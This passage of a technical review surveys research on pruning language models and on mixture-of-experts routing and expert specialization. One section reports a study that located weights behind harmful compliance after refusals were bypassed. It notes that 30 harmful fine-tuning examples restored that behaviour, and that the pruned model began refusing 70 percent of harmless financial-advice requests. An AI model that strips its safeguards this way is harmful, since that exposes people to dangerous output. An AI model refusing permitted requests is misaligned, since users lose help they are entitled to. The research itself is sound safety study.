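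This evidence has two weaknesses. The model was too large to remove each component in turn, so Michaud and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the scores linearly. These estimates agreed fairly well with the true effects for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms) but hardly at all for dimensions of the residual stream (0.05), so the choice of which dimensions to prune was nearly random. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the results don't show how much of their other abilities the models kept.

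### What else a specialized model keeps

If skills use different parts of a model, a model pruned to keep one skill should be poor at the others. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (*Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, 2025) tested this with programming languages. They removed half of the individual weights of CodeLlama-13B without retraining it. Their method multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives on 128 sample texts, then removes the weights with the smallest products. The table shows the percentage of programming problems the models solved in at least one of ten attempts.

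| Samples used for pruning | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

Each model outscored the other pruned models in the language it was pruned for, but the differences were modest. On average, the models lost 8 points in their own language and 12 in the others, and the Python model was almost as good at JavaScript as the JavaScript model. Puccioni and colleagues also found that two versions of Gemma-7B pruned with different mathematics problems kept more similar sets of weights than a version pruned for mathematics and one pruned for translation. They interpret this as evidence that different tasks use different regions of a model. The coding scores suggest that most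 of what a model needs for coding is common to all four languages.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, pruned for a combination of language, subject and task, such as summarizing Korean legal texts. For each of the three, they listed the neurons whose removal barely changed a layer's output on any sample text, then deleted the neurons that appeared on all three lists. In one set of tests, they removed 25 percent of Llama3-8B's parameters to specialize it in German, Chinese or Thai. The resulting models kept 83 percent of the original score in those languages and nearly as much, 80 percent, on general tests in English. For Llama3-70B, the figures were 79 and 77 percent.

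This is useful for making a model smaller, and Zhao and colleagues present the preserved general ability as an advantage. But it is weak evidence of localization, because a model specialized in Thai should have lost far more of its English if the two languages depended on separate neurons. The loss was limited partly because the method deletes a neuron only if it is unimportant on all three lists, and hardly any skill may need such neurons.

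### Thresholds and collapse

The order of removal still matters a lot. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned versions of Qwen2.5 that its developers had specialized in mathematics or coding. They scored each feed-forward neuron by subtracting its average activity on conversation and reading questions from its average activity on the specialty, then dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons first. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models, before and after a short round of fine-tuning on the specialty.

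| Neurons removed | Mathematics | After fine-tuning | Coding | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | – | 85.4 | – |
| 15 percent | 89.2 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| 20 percent | 85.7 | 88.3 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
| 35 percent | 57.9 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 68.3 |

The share of neurons a model can lose before serious damage varies more than the 15 to 20 percent threshold given by Siam and colleagues suggests. The larger mathematics model declined most steeply after 25 percent, while the 1.5-billion-parameter coding model lost a quarter of its score with the first 5 percent. Some of the damage did not show up in accuracy. With 30 percent of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7 percent of the problems, but nearly all of its answers got stuck in a loop or never ended, often after reaching the correct solution.

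By contrast, deleting the roughly 10 percent of neurons most selective for the specialty made performance collapse completely. Those neurons are clearly necessary, but the collapse does not show that they are specific to one skill, as with the core of weights that several languages share.

### A very small set of weights behind harmful answers

The strongest claim of localization from pruning concerns a behaviour rather than a skill. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests once someone has bypassed its training to refuse. They scored each weight W by

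I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, which means that setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that ranked highly on ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

This removed only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered a harmfulness score by 82 percent, even after the researchers had disabled the model's refusals and written the opening of a compliant answer for it. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by at most 5 points. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from the same matrices had practically no effect. Removing weights found with one type of harm, such as malware, also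 reduced other types, such as hate speech.

The method does not make every capability look localized. When Orgad and colleagues used it to remove factual knowledge instead, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion, so they could not remove the knowledge without also reducing harmful answers. The weights behind harmful answers are also not sufficient to produce them, since the model collapses if only those weights remain.

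Training seems to create much of this separation. With the same limit on lost knowledge, but with refusals left in place, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama model and by 48 percent in the version without instruction tuning. Across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the separation went beyond refusal only after the developers had trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. The separation also grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Orgad and colleagues could not separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with considerable damage to the model at 7 billion, and succeeded best at 14 and 32 billion.

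The removal still had side effects. The pruned Llama model refused 70 percent of harmless requests for financial advice, up from 2 percent. The removed weights also probably do not hold a capability in the sense that arithmetic or coding is one. Writing malware takes programming skill, which the pruned models largely kept, and they could still explain why a request was dangerous. The weights seem to control whether the model uses its knowledge for a particular purpose.

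### What relearning can show

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the behaviour that Orgad and colleagues had removed. Thirty examples contain far too little information to teach a model about every kind of harm it was tested on, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. Some of the answers after fine-tuning, though, had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content.

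Quick relearning generally suggests that pruning disabled a skill without removing it. A short round of training changes most weights only slightly, so it can repair a broken connection or route information around a gap, but it is unlikely to rebuild thousands of neurons that work together. For example, if Llama-3.1-8B lost its two operand heads, another head might fetch the numbers after a little training.

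The speed at which a pruned model relearns a skill should be compared with the speed at which a model that never had the skill learns it. Suppose a pruned model regains Python in 1,000 steps. If a similar model that has never seen Python needs 50,000 steps on the same data, the pruned model must have kept most of what it needs. If the other model needs only 1,200, the result shows almost nothing, because Python is easy to learn for a model that knows other programming languages. The comparison model should therefore match the pruned model in size and other skills, and lack only the skill in question.

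The parity experiments come closest to this standard. Michaud and colleagues argue that 1,000 steps are too few to learn a composite problem from nothing, so a network that recovers it that fast must have kept part of the mechanism. The 40 networks that failed to learn from composite problems alone support this argument, but they were trained on a harder problem, the parity of 16 bits instead of 9. A stricter control would reset the pruned networks' weights to random values and train them for the same 1,000 steps.

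The available comparisons for language models are looser. Training from scratch on Python took far more data than retraining a pruned Llama model, but a network with random weights also lacks English and other knowledge that helps with reading code. The recoveries that Siam and colleagues report have the same problem. They fine-tuned on about 7,000 examples, which is too few for a blank network to learn to program, but a capable model that had not been trained on code might learn a fair amount from them. Testing this would require pretraining a second model on data without code, which is expensive.

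Pochinkov and Schoots did not retrain their pruned models because of the cost. They suspected that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a skill rather than hide it, but their accuracy curves cannot show which happened. If a model fails to relearn a skill, as the parity networks did after the group-sparsity penalty, that is better evidence of removal, though it shows only that the skill did not return with that particular data and amount of training.

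## What decides which expert a token is sent to

To prune an ordinary model down to one skill, a researcher must first find the neurons that serve it. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, most of which are idle on any given token. If some experts handled code and others medicine, a developer could remove either skill by deleting its experts. These models therefore seem like the strongest candidates for localized skills, but only if the router chooses experts by skill or subject. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it does.

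### How the router works

In most models, the router is a single matrix with one row, w_i, for each expert. The score of expert i for a token is the dot product of that row with the token's residual vector h (after normalization), and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

s_i = w_i · h, g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

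y = Σ_{i in top k} g_i E_i(h).

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2, and the token's vector has only two numbers, h = (2, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 |

Experts A and B run, and the output is 0.64 times A's output plus 0.24 times B's. Many models rescale the two weights so they add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the next token has the vector (1, 3), the scores are 1, 3, −5 and 2, so B and D run instead. Every layer has its own router and experts, and the router selects experts separately for each token. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

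Without further measures, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn anything. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) therefore added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the variation in how many tokens the experts receive. As Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, early routers also added random noise to the scores, which gave neglected experts a chance. A common form of the penalty today is

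L = N Σ_i f_i p_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is that expert's average weight. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. With perfectly even use, every f_i and p_i is 1/4, and L is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If all tokens go to expert A with an average weight of 0.7, L is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The penalty depends only on how evenly the experts are used, and takes no account of what the tokens are about.

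### Subject or word

The first reports on open models reached different conclusions. The developers of Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, compared how often the router chose each expert on different parts of the Pile, a large text collection that includes scientific papers, code and philosophy. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), Mixtral's developers found no obvious patterns by topic, and the regularities they did find had more to do with syntax. The OpenMoE project reported that a given token tends to go to the same experts whatever the context. The developers of OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, made a similar comparison to Mixtral's across several kinds of text, but found that experts clearly specialized in certain domains.

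Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one trained network, which would have made them more alike, and that OpenMoE had too little training. They also tested how context affects routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding. The first layer used mostly the same experts for the word in both texts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. OpenMoE's finding may therefore describe early layers better than late ones.

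Medical texts are full of medical words, so a difference between medical and other texts could come from the subject or only from the words. A better test compares the same words across subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared which neurons inside the experts mattered most in domains such as mathematics, medicine and code, in six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the difference between domains remained when they compared only tokens that occur in every domain.

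The subject of a text also affects routing. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues picked out the experts with an unusually large share of that domain's neurons, which were 13 to 23 percent of all experts, depending on the model. On new texts, these experts' combined share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points larger for their own domain than for the others, though they also processed plenty of text from other domains.

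### A few experts that every domain uses

Other results from 2026 point to experts that many domains share. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test into nine domains and calculated every expert's average weight in each. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains. From these, they selected the ones that best combined a high average rank with little variation in rank. This left one to five experts in each layer, which they call a standing committee.

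They report that the committee receives most of the routing weight in all domains. Their own layer-by-layer results are more modest:

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Committee size | Median share of weight | Layers with a share above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1 to 3 | 28 percent | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 64 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 42 percent | 10 of 26 |
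| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1 to 5 | 40 percent | 5 of 48 |

The committee receives more than half of the weight in only 15 of 90 layers. Even so, the weight is highly concentrated, since two experts out of 64 would receive about 3 percent if the router used all of them equally. A committee formed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite even though the model also has two shared experts that run on every token, which its developers added so that the others could specialize.

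The domains also favoured nearly the same experts. The top-k sets of two domains had an average intersection over union of 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two sets of eight experts that share seven have an intersection over union of only 7/9, or 0.78.

But the study normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way, for instance with "Answer:", whether the subject is anatomy or law. If these prompts did too, the overlap would be high even if the router had sent the anatomical and legal terms earlier in the questions to quite different experts.

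Committees also appeared in a check on web text in ten languages, which makes it less likely that they are only a product of the test format. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one to four experts per layer again ranked highly across all four groups of languages. Their share of the weight ranged from 12 to 66 percent and was above half in 3 of the 14 layers reported.

In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* interprets this as a core for reasoning and syntax, surrounded by experts for specialized knowledge. The evidence is stronger for syntax than for reasoning, because an expert can process a question word that is common in exam questions without doing any reasoning.

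### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's arithmetic. Because the scores are a matrix W times the token's vector, the difference between the scores of two tokens has a limit:

‖W h − W h′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h − h′‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Two tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores. This bound is loose, so the paper derives a tighter one that accounts for the directions in which real vectors vary. Tokens with very different vectors may still go to the same experts, because the router reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen scores. Measurements on ordinary web text in five models confirmed both points.

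On this account, experts specialize because of how the model arranges its internal states. If medical texts produce similar vectors, the router will send their tokens to similar experts. This is close to true by definition for a router of this kind, so it is compatible with explanations based on words or subjects. It leaves open what determines the vectors in the residual stream, which can reflect the current word, the topic, the writing style and the word that the model is about to produce.

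In an experiment with competition mathematics, the writer of a solution affected which experts were used about as much as the problem did. Researchers took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing, and they compared these sets by intersection over union. Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60 percent. Solutions to different problems by the same writer overlapped about as much, and solutions to the same problem by the same writer overlapped far more.

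This is weak evidence against domain experts, because every text in the comparison was competition mathematics. An expert for algebra might have shown up as a difference between problems, but an expert for mathematics in general could not have. The same researchers also compared a collection of mathematical texts with general web text. The model's internal states were less similar for texts from different collections than for texts from the same one, and less similar states usually went with less similar expert use. The researchers accept that this explains why earlier studies found domain preferences.

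Expert use also changes between reading a prompt and generating a response. The late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon while the model was reading them. Once it started to answer the question, the experts it used diverged from those used for the passage. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the late layers were already preparing the first words of the answer, which in this model are much the same for every prompt. They did not see a comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a Baidu model that doesn't reason at length before answering. A study that records routing only while a model reads a question can therefore overestimate how much different subjects share experts.

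### What a single expert does

Two studies described individual experts and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert carries out a narrow operation, while Lasy and colleagues argue that it serves many unrelated purposes.

Herbst and colleagues examined all the experts in 14 layers of three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Being chosen doesn't guarantee that an expert does much, so they ranked text passages by

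g_i(x) ‖E_i(x)‖,

the expert's weight on a token times the length of its output vector. This measures how much the expert adds to the residual stream. A language model read the 20 passages with the highest peaks, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A second language model then had to tell passages that activated the expert strongly from passages that activated others. For most experts, it achieved an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of selected passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are selected, and 1 is perfect.

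Many of the descriptions name an operation rather than a subject. One expert in OLMoE's layer 15 responds inside LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and promotes closing brackets. Another, in layer 1, completes chemical and biological names such as "glutamine". But some look more like domain experts, including one in OLMoE's layer 4 for patents and legal citations and one in Qwen3 that responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

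To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, if a description implied that an expert completes idioms, that expert should raise the score of "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it went unused 80 percent of the time. An expert picked at random would go unused more often, on 87.5 percent of tokens, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token.

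They also grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into anywhere from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones, and measured how far the words that each expert promoted differed from the average of its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with fine clusters than with broad ones. They take this as a sign that experts specialize in narrow operations rather than broad domains. Part of this gap is expected, because merging clusters hides differences within them. Finer clusters will usually show a larger difference even for an expert that covers a whole domain.

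Lasy and colleagues looked at what the router responds to. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b into features and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then wrote a description of every feature with a language model and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert served a single coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If its features were a random selection, they should fall into about 16.6 clusters, assuming that the clusters are equally large:

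50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The experts were therefore more coherent than chance, but only about a third of the way from chance to covering a single domain. One expert responded to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and to electronic components. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons.

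The prediction of one cluster is rather strict, because medicine might take up several of the 50 clusters, such as anatomy, diseases and procedures. Even a true medical expert could therefore score 3 or 4, which is still far below 11.

It may be useful for one expert to handle unrelated subjects, such as C code and spices, because they interfere little with each other when they seldom appear in the same passage. Similar subjects often appear together. The same reasoning applies to features that share neurons, which interfere little if they rarely occur together.

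### Whether the accounts conflict

The four accounts measure different things:

| Account | Where the study looked | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Mostly the last token of exam questions | Average router weight in each domain |
| Geometry of hidden states | Whole texts and solutions | How similar expert use is between texts |
| Narrow operations | Passages where an expert's output is largest | What the expert responds to and promotes |
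| Superposed specialization | Tokens that the router sends to an expert | How many kinds of content predict the choice |

Most of the results can be true at once. An expert that handles common words will rank highly in every domain and can belong to the committee. Another may receive more medical text than average and still process text on many other subjects. Both patterns arise because similar vectors get similar scores.

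The real conflict is between the claims that an expert does one narrow thing and that it does many unrelated things. Lasy and colleagues tested it by repeating the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under stricter conditions. The second language model now saw 15 passages that contained tokens routed to the expert and 85 that didn't, and the positive passages were no longer chosen for the expert's strongest activity. The average F1 scores were:

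| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Many features, each with its own examples | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. With 15 positive passages in 100, that answer gives only 0.26.

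A description based on an expert's strongest activity seems to capture one of its functions and miss many others. The bracket-closing expert may really close LaTeX brackets, but the router probably also sends it unrelated tokens. The missed functions matter more for localization, because deleting an expert removes everything it does, including what the description leaves out. Even the best descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained, with an average score of 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b.

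None of these studies tested the largest open mixture-of-experts models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. The number of experts might also matter. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing became easier to interpret with many more experts, though most strong models use fewer than that.

### How load balancing works against domain experts

The balancing penalty doesn't discourage experts from specializing by domain if training calculates it over a varied mixture of text. Suppose that experts A and B split all the code evenly, and C and D do the same with all the prose. In a batch that is half code and half prose, each expert handles a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty L has its minimum of 1. If training instead calculates the penalty separately for each document, then in a code file A and B each have a share of 1/2 and the other two have none, so L is 4 × (1/4 + 1/4)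 = 2. The model can reach the minimum for that file only by spreading the code evenly over all four experts.

Real training often comes close to the second case. Developers split each batch among many processors, each of which handles a micro-batch that may contain only a few documents. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most training software calculates the penalty within each micro-batch and then averages the results. This pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over all experts, even when the tokens all come from a single code file. When the team calculated expert use over the whole batch instead, models of up to 42.8 billion parameters did better at predicting text and at other tasks.

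Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain this mathematically. They write each vector in a batch as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is what the tokens share and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. In a simplified model, a router that minimizes the penalty must give every expert nearly the same score for μ. Adding the same number to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so μ has almost no influence on the choice of expert. In a micro-batch that contains only code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, so the penalty trains the router not to use that information.

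If the router has to spread one subject over all the experts, each expert receives a piece of every subject, which may also help explain why experts end up with unrelated jobs. In training OLMoE, one of the two models that Lasy and colleagues studied, the penalty was calculated within micro-batches rather than over the full batches of about 4 million tokens. Its developers still found domain preferences, so the pressure evidently weakens domain experts without eliminating them.

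This effect is hard to measure in an ordinary model because nobody knows the ideal routing. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a setting where the ideal routing is known. They trained small models of 270 million parameters on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The models had a single layer with 32 experts and sent each token to four of them, so every language could have four experts of its own.

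For comparison, the researchers tested routers that assigned tokens to experts by language. Sending every token to its language's experts gave worse predictions than letting the router learn freely. The best router fixed only the half of the tokens most typical of one language and learned where to send the rest, such as digits and punctuation. It predicted better than every fully learned router. Language-specific experts were useful in this setting, but not for every token, which fits the evidence that larger models send common words to the same experts in all domains.

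The researchers measured specialization by purity,

purity = (1/N) Σ_i max_d (f_i^d / f_i),

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and f_i^d is the part of that share from language d. They counted only language-specific tokens. If every expert receives a single language, purity is 1, and if every expert receives all eight equally, it is 1/8. Suppose that half of the experts are pure and the other half take 40 percent of their tokens from their main language. Purity is then (1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.7.

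Researchers trained 98 versions of a model, varying the method for balancing use of the experts, its strength, and the number of text sequences over which it applied. When balancing applied to one sequence at a time, weakening the penalty made the experts more specialized but less evenly used. Balancing over up to 64 sequences largely removed this tradeoff. Four balancing methods gave similar results when each was applied over enough sequences.

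Another common practice, limiting how many tokens each expert may accept, cancelled the benefit. Some training software does this to avoid overloading processors, and the excess tokens skip the experts. Specialized experts exceed the limit whenever a processor receives text in only one language. Under a strict limit, the best models had strong local balancing and little specialization.

Falke and colleagues tested the effect in models of 9.6 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 improved predictions, even though the experts were used equally evenly in both cases. The gains were largest for scientific papers and mathematics. They attribute the gains to better specialization, but they could not measure specialization directly in these models because calculating purity requires known domains.

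The testbed shows that balancing can suppress specialization, but it provides little evidence about whether subjects or words determine the routing. The researchers chose languages with different scripts so that a single token would usually identify its language. A router that used only the current token could therefore achieve high purity. Separating medical from legal text in the same language would be a harder test, because the two share many words.

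Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) come closer to that test in *EMO*, which compares two 14-billion-parameter models trained on the same trillion tokens. One is a standard model, and in the other, all tokens of a document had to choose their experts from a common pool during training. The researchers grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how each model routed them. In the standard model, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of one document were scattered over many groups. In the other model, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, and most tokens of a document fell into the same group.

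The standard model also seems to have balanced its experts over large batches, so wider balancing alone was apparently not enough to make it route mainly by subject. Its routing differed somewhat between subjects, but less than the other model's. When the researchers compared average expert use across 24 domains, the similarity for most pairs of domains was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in the other, especially in later layers.

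## What is lost when experts or their neurons are removed

A model may not need an expert that receives most medical text, because the expert's output may be too small to matter or another expert may do nearly the same job. Deleting an expert also makes the router use a replacement. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token, and the router gives experts A, B and C weights of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.09. If a developer deletes B, the layer runs A and C instead, with rescaled weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The damage depends on what B contributed and how well C replaces it, which routing frequencies don't measure.

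Removing the experts that a model uses least often can severely damage its performance. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open coding model with 480 billion parameters. When they removed the experts that the router chose least often on coding and tool-use text, the model's average score on code-writing tests fell from 63.6 to 1.0 percent. When they also considered how much each expert contributed on that text, the score fell only to 61.9 percent.

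### Scoring neurons inside experts

To compare domains in their six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues scored individual neurons inside the experts. A neuron's score is

I = √( Σ_t (p_t a_t)² ) × ‖w‖,

where p_t is the routing weight of the neuron's expert on token t (zero if the expert doesn't run), a_t is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream for each unit of activation. Suppose a neuron has activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, its expert has a routing weight of 0.5 on both, and w has length 2. The score is √(1.5² + 2²) × 2 = 5. Another neuron with the same length of w reaches an activation of 10 on one token, but its expert has a weight of only 0.1 there. It scores 1 × 2 = 2, so the more active neuron matters less.

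The researchers selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer for each of nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had a group of free-form text and a group of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free-form text. Neuron sets from two samples of the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, depending on the model. Sets from different groups overlapped by 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected for random sets.

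Each domain's set includes neurons from many experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 10 percent of experts with the most neurons from a domain's set held 67 percent of that set. Domains that use the same expert also often rely on different neurons within it. The sets for two domains shared 16 percent of their neurons. They could have shared about 29 percent if domains differed only in which experts they used, with each expert contributing its neurons in the same order to every domain.

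This helps reconcile the conflicting accounts of routing. An expert with many neurons for medicine may also have some for law and code, so the router can prefer it for medical text even though the expert as a whole has no clear domain. Across the six models, the median correlation between an expert's relative share of a domain's neurons and the router's preference for it in that domain ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because a neuron's importance score rises with every token its expert receives. Correcting for the number of tokens lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38.

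The correlations don't show whether the router learns to send medical text to experts that already have suitable neurons, or the neurons become medical because the router sends them medical text. Training keeps changing which neurons matter. In OLMoE, the neuron rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34, although the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points from the first checkpoint to the finished model.

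### Subject, word and format

To separate the effect of subject from that of vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every sample of every group, which made up 9 to 16 percent of all token positions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, overlap between groups rose from 16 to 29 percent, so common tokens account for some of the sharing. But overlap within a group also rose, from 66 to 72 percent. Across the six models, 74 to 91 percent of the original gap between within-group and between-group overlap remained, so the same token activates different neurons in different contexts.

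The format of the text also matters. Neuron sets for the same subject overlapped by an average of 35 percent between free-form text and multiple-choice questions, compared with 61 to 67 percent between two samples in the same format (averaged over several set sizes). A set of "medical neurons" therefore depends partly on whether the researcher collected medical articles or medical exams. Within a single format, the sets still differed clearly between subjects.

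### Removing the neurons for one domain

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10 percent for one group to zero and ran tests from the same domain. The table gives accuracy before and after removal for two of the six models. C-Eval is a Chinese exam, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
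|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 87.2 → 0.0 | 96.3 → 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, free-form | 76.4 → 0.0 | 96.7 → 0.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, free-form | 83.4 → 29.7 | 83.6 → 76.4 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, multiple-choice | 83.4 → 26.8 | 83.6 → 40.0 |
| HellaSwag | Chat, free-form | 77.6 → 34.4 | 83.5 → 77.8 |
| HellaSwag | Chat, multiple-choice | 77.6 → 37.9 | 83.5 → 70.7 |

After their code neurons were removed, all six models scored at most 0.4 percent on HumanEval and MBPP. Removing a random 10 percent of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the code neurons are clearly necessary. The results for Chinese and chat are weaker and vary by model. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for free-form Chinese lowered the score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam, by only about 7 points.

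In one case, removing the neurons for medical exam questions raised a model's score on a medical test. Qwen1.5-MoE, the oldest of the six models, went from 14.6 to 46.4 percent. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and removing the neurons only changed which answer it favoured.

Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, so the results don't show whether a model without its code neurons can still do mathematics or hold a conversation. There is reason to doubt that it can, because the score used to select neurons measures their importance for one domain without subtracting their importance for others. Each set therefore includes neurons that other domains need. When the researchers took the top 12.5 percent of neurons, the sets for two different groups shared 22 to 31 percent of them. The test scores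 that fell to nearly zero came from tests with written answers, so a general loss of writing ability could explain the drop.

### Removing the experts for one domain

Tests on other domains do exist for whole experts, in a much larger model. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. They ranked the experts by total routing weight on mathematics, science and coding problems. For each subject, they then removed the experts that ranked in the top 128 for that subject but for neither of the others. The scores were:

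| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Coding | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing a subject's experts lowered the score in that subject by roughly 7 to 12 points and changed the other scores by at most 2.3 points in either direction, a double dissociation for every pair of subjects. This specificity comes partly from the design, which excluded any expert that two subjects shared. The model kept 83 to 88 percent of its score in the affected subject, so most of what it needs for mathematics must lie outside the experts specific to mathematics.

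Another experiment also suggests that domains share many experts. Dong and colleagues scored experts on 25 sample problems per domain, multiplying each expert's routing weight by the magnitude of its output and giving more weight to tokens that the layer changed most. They kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer, half the total, and deleted the rest. With a separate selection for each domain, the average score over eight tests was 66.6, compared with 67.2 for the intact model and 17.4 when a random half was kept. A single selection for all the domains still scored 61.5, which it could not have done if each domain needed mostly its own experts. Finance was the exception, falling from 82.1 to 58.0 with the common selection but only to 78.8 with its own.

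### Keeping coding in the largest open models

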